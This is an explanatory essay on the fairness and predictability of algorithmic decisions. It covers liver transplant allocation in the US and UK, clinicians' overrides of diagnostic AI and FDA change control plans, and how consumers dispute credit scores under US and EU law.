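Most exception scores depend on the "median MELD at transplant", the middle score among recent liver recipients at hospitals near the donor's hospital. A typical exception score is this median minus 3 points, according to OPTN's *Updated Median MELD at Transplant Scores in Effect Sept. 25* (2025). A patient with a standard liver-cancer exception must generally wait about six months before the exception score applies.

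Boards deciding on exceptions consider how much good a liver will do the patient, which MELD leaves out, as well as how much danger the patient is in. UPMC's *Denied Candidates for MELD Score Exception Requests for Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026) summarises an analysis of national data in which patients who were refused had more and larger tumours than those who were approved, and higher levels of AFP, a blood marker of liver cancer. On urgency alone, the refused patients would have had the stronger case, but aggressive cancers are more likely to return after a transplant.

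### What one exception does to other patients

Suppose five patients with the same blood group are waiting near a hospital where a donor has died. The median MELD at transplant there is 28, so an exception is worth 25 points. Erik, the man with the small tumour, has completed the waiting period.

| Patient | Calculated MELD | Rank without the exception | Score with the exception | Rank with the exception |
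|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 31 | 1 | 31 | 1 |
| Ben | 27 | 2 | 27 | 2 |
| Carla | 24 | 3 | 24 | 4 |
| Dev | 22 | 4 | 22 | 5 |
| Erik | 7 | 5 | 25 | 3 |

If three livers become available before anyone's condition changes, Erik gets the third and Carla gets none. Carla's illness hasn't changed, but her chances are worse because of a request she had no say in. If the next liver comes from a hospital where the median is 26, Erik's exception gives him only 23 points, so he ranks below Carla and above Dev.

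When OPTN gives Erik 25 points, it treats him as needing a liver about as urgently as someone whose blood tests produce a 25. Moving him ahead of Carla corrects the ranking if his need is that urgent and introduces an error if it isn't. The exception helps Erik much less if other patients get exceptions too, because he benefits only by moving ahead of others on the list.

In US heart allocation, a patient can gain priority through an exception before a board reviews the request. *High Rate of Transplantation Prior to Review of Status Exception Requests* examined patients whose doctors had requested a higher status for them in this way. More than a quarter received a heart before the regional review board had received their application. The board later refused the exceptions of 115 recipients, who had bypassed more than 7,000 other potential recipients in the rankings. Each heart could have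 gone to only one of those bypassed, so up to 115 people may have missed a transplant because of requests that were later refused, and the board could not undo the transplants. Liver patients who need the board's approval can't overtake anyone until the board approves the request or the 21 days run out, but a patient with a good case may deteriorate in the meantime.

### From regional boards to a national board

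Until 2019, each of OPTN's 11 regions had its own review board. When OPTN (2017) proposed a national board, it said that patients whose scores understated their illness had no national system giving them similar access to transplants.

*Fair is fair* cites a study of close to 79,000 patients between 2005 and 2012, which found that the regions where livers were least scarce had the largest shares of waiting patients with exceptions. This is evidence against the theory that doctors in areas with few livers were using exceptions to compensate, as some people suspected. The shares can't show which boards were lenient, because they also depend on how many patients had liver cancer and how often doctors applied.

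The National Liver Review Board began work with three specialist boards on 14 May 2019, according to *18 Month Impact of the National Liver Review Board*. In a January 2019 policy notice, OPTN (2019) said that a formula based on the median score would make exception points more uniform, and that automating the standard exceptions would remove needless delays. The formula also limited how far exceptions could push patients ahead. *Fair is fair* links earlier exceptions to a steady rise in the median score at transplant, which meant that patients without an exception had to be sicker to receive a liver.

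In another January notice, OPTN (2019) planned to measure the median within 250 nautical miles of the hospital where the patient was waiting, together with new rules for distributing livers. A federal court order dated 17 May 2019, three days after the national board began work, restored the old distribution boundaries. As Transplant Living told patients, the board continued and their existing exception scores did not change. The new distribution rules took effect in February 2020.

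The circles also created an inequality, because exception scores were higher for patients at centres with a higher local median, as OPTN acknowledged in *Calculate Median MELD at Transplant Around the Donor Hospital*. Two cancer patients competing for the same liver could have different points only because they were registered at different centres. Since 2022, OPTN has measured the median around the donor's hospital, so both now get the same points in any one match. But a patient with an exception no longer has a single score, because the points depend on where each liver comes from. Doctors can at least look up the points in advance in the tables of medians that OPTN publishes on its *Current policy & guidance* page and updates about every six months.

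### Whether exceptions are worth too many points

If exception points are set correctly, patients with an exception should be about as likely to die or drop off the waiting list as other patients with the same score. *Waitlist Outcomes for Exception Candidates Following the Implementation of MMaT/250 Score*, a conference study, compared these risks before and after the change of February 2020. Before the change, patients with exceptions for conditions other than liver cancer had a risk similar to that of patients without exceptions. Afterwards, their risk was about twice as high (a ratio of 2.08, with a plausible range from 1.06 to 4.06), which suggests that they were getting too few points.

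For liver-cancer patients the ratio was 1.67, but the range was 0.93 to 3.01, so the difference could be due to chance. Access to transplants fell for both groups. The pandemic began soon after the new rules, so their effect is hard to isolate.

Evidence also suggests that liver-cancer patients still get too many points. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* (2023) concludes that the American reforms reduced these patients' advantage, but that they still had shorter waiting times, higher transplant rates and lower death rates than other patients. A Canadian transplant centre serving the four Atlantic provinces gave liver-cancer patients 22 points on listing until 2020, and later used the median MELD score at transplant minus 3. *Median Meld at Transplant Minus 3 Reduces the Mortality of Non-Hepatocellular Carcinoma* reports that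 deaths among patients without liver cancer then fell, which suggests that the earlier policy had harmed them. The study compares two periods at a single centre, so other changes in care could account for part of the fall.

On balance, the evidence suggests that a single deduction of 3 points is too generous for some diagnoses and too strict for others. More reviewers would not fix this, because the error is in the size of the award.

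OPTN's *Updates to National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Guidance* (2025) revised the guidance for reviewers from July 2025 and further aligned the liver-cancer rules with a standard system for reading liver scans. That June, a subcommittee discussed automatic approval for diagnoses that the board nearly always approves, and one member suggested starting with cancer patients whose treatment has left no visible tumour (OPTN, 2025). Like gold carding in insurance, automatic approval would save time and make the result easier to predict, but exceptions approved without review would still move other patients down the list.

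### The UK's Transplant Benefit Score

MELD gives priority to the sickest patients, who may not be the ones who gain most from a transplant. *Benefit in liver transplantation* reports that after Germany adopted MELD in 2006, the average score at which patients received a liver through the regular process rose from 25 to 34. Survival after a transplant is worse for patients with scores above 30.

The UK changed to a different principle in 2018. Researchers had compared several ways of allocating livers in a simulation, and *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and produced the most years of life. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body in charge of organ donation, now offers most livers from brain-dead adult donors using the Transplant Benefit Score:

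benefit = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant

NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) lists 16 facts about the patient and 6 about the donor that are used to calculate the score, including the age of each. The computer recalculates the score for every liver, so a patient may rank first for one and tenth for the next. Like MELD, the score comes from statistical formulas that researchers fitted to past records.

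Allen, Taylor and colleagues found in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that deaths on the waiting list fell in the scheme's first two years and that survival after transplants did not get worse. But a scheme can treat one group badly even if it improves the average.

### The complaint about age

Patient groups say that this has happened to younger people. PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) objects that the formula covers only the first five years after a transplant, so it ignores most of the extra life a young person may gain. The response also quotes a published criticism that the algorithm "prioritises older patients for transplantation" by predicting that benefit rises with age.

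Suppose, for example, that Priya, aged 30, would on average live 3.5 of the next five years without a transplant and 4.6 with one. George, aged 62, would live 2.0 without one and 4.1 with one. George's benefit is 2.1 years and Priya's is 1.1, so he gets the liver. Priya might gain far more over 20 years, but the score includes only the first five. There is still a case for choosing George, because he is more likely to die soon without a transplant and predictions 20 years ahead are much less certain.

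The issue matters particularly to people with primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC), a bile duct disease that doctors often diagnose in a patient's twenties or thirties. It can cause severe itching and repeated infections, which the score reflects poorly. British patients with these symptoms can instead join a separate list for "variant syndromes", as *Evaluation and management of primary sclerosing cholangitis patients awaiting liver transplantation* explains. For each liver that reaches the ordinary adult lists, the computer has a 10 per cent chance of picking the variant list, whose patients it ranks by waiting time. Doctors have more freedom with livers from donors whose hearts have stopped, because NHS Blood and Transplant offers those to a transplant centre, which can choose among its own patients.

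None of this lets a patient contest their score. A national appeals panel considers people who don't meet the usual criteria for joining the waiting list, but not their priority once they are on it. The charity PSC Support describes patients' anxiety and frustration at being unable to understand or query their priority in *NLOS*, its September 2025 response to a draft official review. It supports the review's proposal for an appeals process and argues that patients must first be able to see their scores.

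An appeal would suit a patient with a wrong test result or an unusual illness, but it is poorly suited to the complaint about age because every young patient shares it. If Priya won extra points because of her age, she would move ahead of 30-year-olds who hadn't appealed. Changing the formula would treat all young patients alike, though some older patients would then wait longer.

The official review accepted much of the complaint. According to PSC Support, its draft linked longer waits for PSC patients to the weight given to age, and recommended that the new scheme not use age as an unadjusted variable. It also proposed standard exception points for certain diagnoses, which would bring the UK closer to the American system. Leaving age out altogether may reduce accuracy only slightly in some groups. *Optimizing Liver Transplant Allocation for Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026) presents an American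 benefit score that excludes age, sex and race, and reports that including them would not have meaningfully changed the ranking. That study covers only liver cancer, so the result may not hold for PSC.

NHS Blood and Transplant can revise the score without waiting for a new scheme. It updated the estimates behind the score in October 2022, and in May 2023 it stopped counting whether a patient was in hospital. *National Liver Offering Scheme* (NHS Blood and Transplant, 2021) records that an earlier attempt at such an update produced unexpected results, so updates need testing. Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that implementation would follow. The policy in force from October 2025 still included age. PSC Support has asked that centres stay free to choose recipients until the new scheme has proved fair, pointing out that some changes agreed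 earlier had not been implemented after more than five years.

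## Diagnostic AI: clinicians' corrections and controlled updates

In diagnosis, the first person to see the AI's output is usually a clinician who can change the result immediately, whereas a patient appealing an insurer's denial has to wait for someone else to change it. For example, if software marks a blood clot on a lung scan, a radiologist might decide that the mark is only a blur from the patient's breathing and report no clot before anyone treats the patient.

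Hospitals rely on clinicians to catch diagnostic software's mistakes, but the evidence that their overrides make diagnoses more reliable is weaker than one might expect.

### An experiment with 227 radiologists

For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. Each radiologist worked with and without an AI model's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history, in all four combinations. The clinical history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, while the AI used only the X-ray. No definitive test exists for most of these chest conditions, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists.

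In the August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues report that the AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, but that showing them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Showing them the clinical history reduced their average error by 4 per cent.

The radiologists had not ignored the AI, since their estimates moved about 18 per cent closer to its predictions. The advice helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when the AI was unsure, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. To explain this, the researchers fitted a model of how a radiologist combines two pieces of evidence:

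ln(final odds) = *b* × ln(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + *d* × ln(radiologist's own odds)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the AI makes this prediction for patients who have the condition than for patients who don't. Someone who weighs both pieces of evidence correctly has *b* = *d* = 1. The estimates were *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI far too little weight compared with their own opinion.

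Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's prediction has a likelihood ratio of 9. If the prediction is independent of the radiologist's judgement, the odds should rise to 9 to 4, a probability of 69 per cent. With the estimated weights, the radiologist's estimate rises only to about 34 per cent.

The same radiologist can also change their estimate too much. The radiologist and the AI read the same X-ray and may both rely on the same faint shadow. If the radiologist has already allowed for the shadow, the AI's prediction may add very little, say a ratio of 1.2 instead of 9, and the correct answer is then about 23 per cent. A radiologist who treats the AI as an independent second opinion still ends up at 34 per cent. Agarwal and colleagues found that the model that best fitted the data included both mistakes, underweighting the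 AI's prediction and treating it as independent. Underweighting alone would have made the advice less useful but could not have made anyone's diagnoses worse.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a later experiment on AI recommendations, also finds that people on average give the advice too little weight. Individuals vary a lot, though. In the radiology experiment, 48 per cent of the radiologists did better with the AI than without it, and neither experience nor unassisted accuracy reliably predicted which ones did.

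### How often an override is right

A more direct count comes from a trial in which pathologists had used biopsies to confirm the right answer in every case. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) analysed how 22 endoscopists assessed videos of Barrett's oesophagus with and without AI advice. Barrett's oesophagus is a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. The table shows totals of the published counts for decisions made with the AI.

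| | Doctor's final diagnosis right | Doctor's final diagnosis wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 715 | 165 | 880 |
| AI wrong | 55 | 99 | 154 |
| Total | 770 | 264 | 1,034 |

The doctors were right in 69 per cent of these cases without the AI and 74 per cent with it, so the advice helped. But the AI alone was right in 85 per cent. The doctors overrode it 220 times and were right in 55 of those cases, or one in four. More than half of the overrides would have had to be right to raise accuracy above the AI's 85 per cent.

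In 154 of the 165 harmful cases, the doctor had made the wrong diagnosis without the AI and kept to it. Asked why they had disregarded the advice, doctors often could give no reason except that it "did not feel right". The four experts were right in 14 of their 60 overrides, no better than the non-experts, who were right in 41 of 160.

Roser and colleagues suggest that "blind trust" in the AI would have produced around 16 per cent more correct assessments. That figure includes the 165 errors that doctors would have avoided but not the 55 AI errors that they would have accepted. The net gain would have been 110 correct decisions, or about 11 per cent. The videos contained far more cancers and precancerous changes than a doctor would see in routine practice, so the figures might differ in a clinic.

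Clinicians who trust AI blindly can fail to override its mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced readers.

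Doctors do not always learn from seeing the results, either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians treated fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly labelled as highly or barely sensitive to a medicine. All the patients were equally sensitive, but the physicians struggled to learn this, even though they received feedback after treatment that could have shown it.

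The clinician can also cause the AI's mistake. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, another review, reports an experiment by Edström and colleagues in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound. Their advice on whether to take a biopsy was right 69.8 per cent of the time before they saw the AI's result and 69.2 per cent afterwards. The AI's own accuracy ranged from 40 to 100 per cent depending on the operator, because it analysed the images each operator produced. Five patients are too few to say much about thyroid disease, but the experiment shows that the same images can mislead both the clinician and the AI, in which case neither is a good check on the other.

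### Overrides in a working hospital system

Doctors may behave differently when real patients are at stake. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied 117,063 lung scans read by 389 radiologists in an American hospital system that introduced AI to detect pulmonary embolism, a clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. Radiologists agreed with the AI 97 per cent of the time when it found no clot and 84 per cent of the time when it flagged one. Some of that difference is expected because most scans show no clot, so the AI's flags are more likely to be wrong than its negative results.

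Radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the AI's flags in the first year and 12 per cent by the second, after which the rate settled. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have become more deferential. These explanations have opposite implications for patients, and the rejection rate alone doesn't show which is right. Patient death rates stayed roughly the same after the AI was introduced, but many things besides the reading of one scan affect whether a patient survives.

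Follow-up scans give some further evidence, though it is hard to interpret. Some patients had another scan within 30 days of a radiologist diagnosing a clot that the AI had not found. In 54 per cent of these later scans, the AI and the radiologist agreed that there was no clot. The radiologist might have been wrong the first time, or treatment might have dissolved the clot. Fewer than 4 per cent of patients came back for such a scan, and they were probably not typical.

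The variation between radiologists matters most for predictability. Even after years of use, some rejected half of the AI's flags while others accepted nearly all. Two patients with the same scan and the same flag could therefore get different diagnoses depending on who was on duty, even if neither asked for a review.

### Huq's argument against adding a human

The legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, argues that human review of a machine's decisions can make a system less accurate overall. He writes mainly about governments that use algorithms in criminal justice and welfare, but the reasoning applies to hospitals too. A good algorithm often makes fewer mistakes than a person, and a reviewer will miss some of its errors and introduce new ones. If only one kind of result can be reviewed, such as a refusal, the new errors will also be unevenly distributed.

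Huq supports this with studies in which probation officers adjusted the scores of tools that predict reoffending and made them less accurate. He also points to American federal sentencing, where differences between judges rose sharply, almost doubling in some places, after the Supreme Court made the sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005. The sentencing example is weaker evidence because there is no correct sentence to compare with. It shows that discretion made sentences less consistent, but not whether it made them less accurate.

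Arithmetic shows when Huq is right. If the doctor's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, overriding the model whenever they disagree improves accuracy only if the doctor is more accurate than the model. Suppose the model gets 340 of 400 yes-or-no diagnoses right (85 per cent) and the doctor is right 75 per cent of the time. The doctor gets 45 of the model's 60 errors right, but gets 85 of its 340 correct answers wrong. They therefore disagree 130 times, and the doctor is right in 45 of those cases, or 35 per cent. If the doctor were right 90 per cent of the time, they would disagree 88 times and the doctor would be right in 54 of those cases, or 61 per cent.

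One reply to Huq is that some systems are worse than their reviewers. Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* makes the same case against individual appeals but also describes MiDAS, a system Michigan introduced in 2013 to handle unemployment claims. Of 40,195 claims its algorithm tagged as fraudulent, about 85 per cent were not. When people worked with the system, about 44 per cent of the fraud findings were false, which Psyche calls not much better than flipping a coin. If the two groups of claims were similar, human involvement still roughly halved the share of false accusations.

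The other reply is that a reviewer may have information the system lacks. A doctor who is less accurate than the model overall can be more accurate for particular patients. In Agarwal and colleagues' example, a cloudy patch on an X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood. Pus from pneumonia is most likely, but if the patient has no cough, cancer becomes more likely. An AI given only the X-ray can't take the missing cough into account. In research on child-welfare screening summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, letting staff consider further information and override a risk score led to better results.

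Huq accepts that people can supply facts that a database lacks. But he objects that one person's successful correction reveals little about the overall mix of errors, and he would rather have regulators audit the system's performance. An audit, however, comes too late to help the patient being diagnosed. If the doctor knows that the patient has no cough, there is no benefit in withholding that fact until the next audit.

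A hospital could try to keep the useful overrides and avoid the rest by deciding in advance who reads which case. Agarwal and colleagues calculated such a policy for one condition, cloudy patches in the lungs. It assigns cases to the AI when the AI's prediction is confident and to radiologists when it is not. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. As the cost rises, the share of cases involving radiologists grows to about half, and in most of those the radiologist does better without seeing the AI's prediction. The calculation considers one condition at a time, whereas a real X-ray may show several. It also assumes that radiologists keep making the mistakes they made in the experiment. If they learned to combine the evidence correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI help.

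### Why a validated model normally stays fixed

Correcting an AI's reading of a scan can help that patient without being a good reason to change the software. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish overseeing one output in real time, as when a radiologist fixes an AI-generated report, from overseeing the system, as when a developer retrains a model because its performance has drifted. Overseeing the system usually involves data from many cases.

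Before a manufacturer sells a diagnostic model, it tests a particular version on patients whose diagnosis is known. The test might show that the model detects 88 per cent of clots and correctly clears 86 per cent of patients without clots. Those figures apply only to that version. If the model retrained itself after a radiologist corrected it, its answers could change for unrelated patients, and the hospital would be relying on test results for a version it no longer uses.

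Repeating the test after each correction would not solve this. Developers who keep adjusting a model and checking it against the same cases will gradually fit it to those cases, and the results will overstate its performance. They would need new patients with confirmed diagnoses for each test.

Many corrections are also wrong. In Roser and colleagues' trial, the doctor's final diagnosis was wrong in 165 of the 220 disputed cases, so a developer who retrained the AI on those diagnoses would have trained it mostly on wrong answers. Biopsy results would have been a much better source. A doctor's correction is useful mainly as a sign that someone should look at the case again.

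A fixed model also makes it easier for clinicians to challenge individual results. *Shaping Our Tools* (2020), a chapter on decision-support software for professionals, notes that users of an opaque model have to infer its reasoning from its inputs and outputs. If the relation between the two keeps changing, users have little basis for that inference. Lending raises a similar problem when a model changes after a refused applicant has acted on its advice.

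A model that never changes gets worse as hospitals buy new scanners and treat different patients. The usual compromise is to keep the model fixed between releases and test each update before releasing it.

### Change control plans

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices, including diagnostic software. Manufacturers normally need a new submission for each significant change to a device. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets them make planned changes without a new submission, according to McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*, a note on the December 2024 guidance. The manufacturer describes the changes in its original application, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the device.

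The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan describe the planned modifications, explain how they will be developed, tested and introduced, and assess their impact. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that such guidance is not legally enforceable. A manufacturer could propose a different kind of plan, but it would have to persuade the FDA that the device would stay safe and effective.

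The FDA had accepted a change control plan several years before it wrote the guidance. The plan was part of the manufacturer's application for Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020. This software shows nurses and other non-specialists how to move an ultrasound probe to get usable pictures of the heart. Under the current guidance, a plan for similar software might work as follows.

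The manufacturer could plan to retrain the model every year on images from additional patients. In the plan, it would state what kind of data it will add and which parts of the software will stay the same.

The test protocol would set the standard before anyone has seen the new version. For example, nurses could scan 200 new patients with both versions, and cardiologists would grade the pictures without knowing which version produced each one. The manufacturer would release the update only if the new version gave at least as many usable pictures as the old one, both overall and among patients who are hard to scan. If the new version failed, hospitals would keep the old one.

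In the impact assessment, the manufacturer would set out what could go wrong. For example, retraining might improve the guidance on average but make it worse for patients with unusual anatomy. The manufacturer would explain how its tests would detect this and why the expected benefit justifies the remaining risk.

The manufacturer could not later use this plan to make the software diagnose heart failure, because that would be a different purpose. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance sets out when a modification still needs a new submission and what manufacturers must do about labelling.

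Such a plan can use clinicians' corrections without changing the model immediately. The manufacturer could collect disputed cases for a year, have specialists or laboratory tests establish the right diagnosis, and add those cases to the training data for the next release. A correction would then help the patient concerned immediately, but would help other patients only after the new release had been tested. Known faults would persist in the meantime, though, so a hospital that finds the software misses clots in patients with a certain implant should warn its radiologists that day instead of waiting for the update.

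### When a better model makes the team worse

Such a plan protects patients against a less accurate new version, but it may not protect them against a more accurate one that makes different mistakes. Clinicians who have used a model for a year may know where it tends to fail, and an update can make that knowledge out of date.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, demonstrated this with people who had to spot faulty products on a simulated assembly line with an AI's advice. Participants learned from experience when to accept the advice. An update that made the AI more accurate could still make the team perform worse if it introduced errors where people had learned to trust the AI. The researchers proposed measuring this risk with a compatibility score:

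compatibility = (cases that both versions get right) ÷ (cases that the old version gets right)

A score of 1 means that the new version makes no new errors. Suppose a doctor has ten patients and knows that the old version fails on people with pacemakers. Patients 9 and 10 have pacemakers, so she ignores the software and diagnoses them correctly herself, but she accepts its answer for the other eight. The manufacturer could release either of two updates.

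| Patient | Old version | Update A | Update B | What the doctor does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | Right | Right | Right | Accepts the answer |
| 8 | Right | Wrong | Right | Accepts the answer |
| 9 | Wrong | Right | Right | Decides herself |
| 10 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Decides herself |
| Software alone | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | |
| Compatibility | | 7 ÷ 8 = 0.875 | 8 ÷ 8 = 1 | |
| Doctor and software together | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | |

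Both updates raise the software's accuracy from 80 to 90 per cent, so they would score the same in a test of the software alone. With update A, however, the doctor accepts a wrong answer for patient 8, because the software had always been right about such patients before. Update B doesn't lead her into any mistake of this kind.

The doctor could learn where update A fails, but that takes time. In the hospital system Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, radiologists took about a year to reach a stable rate of disagreement with the AI.

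Bansal and colleagues also tested ordinary retraining on data about reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, and found that it did not produce compatible updates. Their remedy changes what the model minimises during training:

training loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases that the old version got right

A larger λ penalizes new errors more heavily, so the new version stays closer to what users know, but its accuracy may improve less. A manufacturer could get a perfect compatibility score by changing nothing, so the score is useful only alongside accuracy.

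The score also counts all new errors as equally harmful, although the danger depends on what clinicians have learned. Participants in the assembly-line experiment got immediate feedback on their decisions, but radiologists often never find out whether a diagnosis was right, and the experiments described above suggest that many doctors have only a rough idea of when to distrust an AI. Doctors who override the AI more or less at random have no accurate knowledge of its errors that an update could make outdated. An incompatible update is therefore likely to do the most harm among the clinicians who use the software best.

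In *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, Ötleş, Denton and Wiens (2023) later extended the idea to models that rank patients by risk, as many hospital warning systems do. They compared pairs of patients in which one died and the other survived. Their score is the share of pairs ranked correctly by the old model that the new model also ranks correctly. Using intensive-care records, they produced updates that were more compatible than those from standard methods of choosing a model, without losing accuracy. They did not test the updates with doctors at work, so it is unknown how much patients would benefit.

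The same problem affects large language models. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff et al., 2024) found that when developers replaced the general model underneath a specialised one, the updated system got some cases wrong that the previous one had got right. It also found that a different training method could remove up to 40 per cent of these new errors.

A manufacturer is free to add a compatibility test to a change control plan. It could run both versions on the same patients, give hospitals a list of the kinds of cases where the new version makes new errors, and have clinicians try the new version before its release. Hospitals would need their own records to check the effect afterwards. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision. Once the true diagnosis is known, a hospital can use these records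 to calculate what share of overrides were right, and whether that share fell after an update.

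## Credit scoring: disputes and the stability of lending rules

To judge a loan applicant, a lender usually buys a credit report, a record of the person's debts and payments, from a credit bureau. Equifax, Experian and TransUnion are the nationwide bureaus in the United States, and the best-known German one is SCHUFA. A statistical model turns the report into a credit score, which estimates how likely the person is to repay.

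A lender needs dependable estimates of default because it sets interest rates before it knows who will repay. Suppose it makes 1,000 loans of $10,000 and expects 30 borrowers to default, with half of each defaulted loan lost. It expects to lose $150,000, so it must charge every borrower about 1.5 per cent of the loan to cover defaults.

Applicants need stable rules because improving a credit record can take months or years. Huang and Grote cite Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's argument that people can plan their lives only if society works in a regular, understandable and correctable way. A bank that never changed its rules would still fail this standard if it never fixed its mistakes.

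### One refused loan in America

Suppose Lena, a nurse who earns $40,000 a year and owes $10,000, applies for a $15,000 car loan. The lender's system refuses her automatically. Her credit report lists a missed card payment that she says she made on time. She can dispute the record, ask for an explanation, contest the refusal, or change her finances and apply again.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act generally gives a lender 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses, it must give the main reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. If it used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the credit bureau and tell her that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors. Neither law makes the lender reconsider the loan, so an applicant who gets an error corrected may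 still have to apply again.

A credit bureau generally has 30 days from receiving a dispute to investigate it, or 45 if the consumer found the problem in a free annual report, according to Money Talks News' *Trump's CFPB Closed 86% of Its Open Supervisory Actions*. The bureau passes the dispute to the company that supplied the record, and the bureau must then correct or delete anything that is wrong or that it cannot verify. If Lena's card issuer doesn't answer, the missed payment comes off her report.

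The law lets a bureau drop a dispute that it reasonably considers frivolous or irrelevant, for example because the consumer hasn't given enough information to investigate. The bureau must then notify the consumer within five business days and give its reasons. The standard for triggering an investigation is low, but the bureau is the first to judge whether the consumer has met it.

### The same refusal in Europe

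Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision (passage quoted in Huang and Grote).

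In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. For years, credit bureaus had been able to argue that Article 22 didn't apply to them because they only calculated scores and the lender made the decision. The case involved a woman who had been refused a loan and wanted to know how SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, had scored her. SCHUFA withheld the weights as a trade secret. After the ruling, a rejected applicant in Germany might contest the score with SCHUFA as well as the refusal with the lender. The ruling may not apply if the lender gives the score only modest weight beside other information.

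In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the check had used their data. The company might provide this by saying how far different data would have changed the result (a counterfactual explanation), but a complex formula would not be enough. If a company claims trade secrecy, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

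Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the part that a high-risk AI system played in a decision, but it would not entitle Lena to a new decision. It covers credit scoring, including cases where a person makes the final decision with the system's help. In 2026 the EU postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties but depends on the same classification of systems, so it is unclear whether an applicant for credit can rely on it before December 2027.

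### What should reverse a refusal

A right to contest is of little use if nobody knows what would count as a good objection. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, look for objections that a lender should accept by its own standards. They separate three decisions about an applicant. In the formulas, 1 means approval:

ideal decision = 1 if the applicant would repay

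justified decision = 1 if *p*(*x*) > τ

actual decision = 1 if *p̂*(*x̃*) > τ

Here *x* is the applicant's true data, *p*(*x*) is the true probability of repayment for people with such data, and τ is the lowest probability the lender accepts. The lender doesn't know *x* or *p* for certain, so it uses recorded data *x̃* and a model's estimate *p̂*.

Suppose the approval threshold τ is 95 per cent and the model puts Lena's chance of repayment at 93 per cent. If the figure rises to 96 per cent once the missed payment is removed from her record, the lender should approve her, because the refusal came from wrong data. She could also have evidence that the model didn't use, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job that makes repayment almost certain.

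A more surprising ground for dispute is predictive multiplicity, which means that several equally well-supported models disagree about the same person. If the lender could just as well have used a model that approves Lena, its reason for refusing her is weak. But accepting this objection could make lending much less predictable, because many applicants near the threshold might find an equally good model that approves them. The result would then depend on who objected, as with Aisha's mortgage. A lender could avoid that by running several models for every applicant and following the majority.

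Freiesleben and colleagues argue that explanations alone give weaker grounds for disputing a decision. If Lena learned that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances, she would have good reason to suspect the model. But she would have found an error only near her case, and the refusal might still be right. They also argue that EU law already gives people some rights to the stronger kinds of evidence, though this is their interpretation, not a court ruling.

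### The growth in complaints

Americans who are dissatisfied with a credit bureau can also complain to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency that forwards complaints to companies and tracks their responses. The totals below cover all financial products and come from the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026).

| Year | Complaints |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 352,400 |
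| 2021 | 994,000 |
| 2023 | 1,657,600 |
| 2024 | 3,187,900 |
| 2025 | 6,635,400 |

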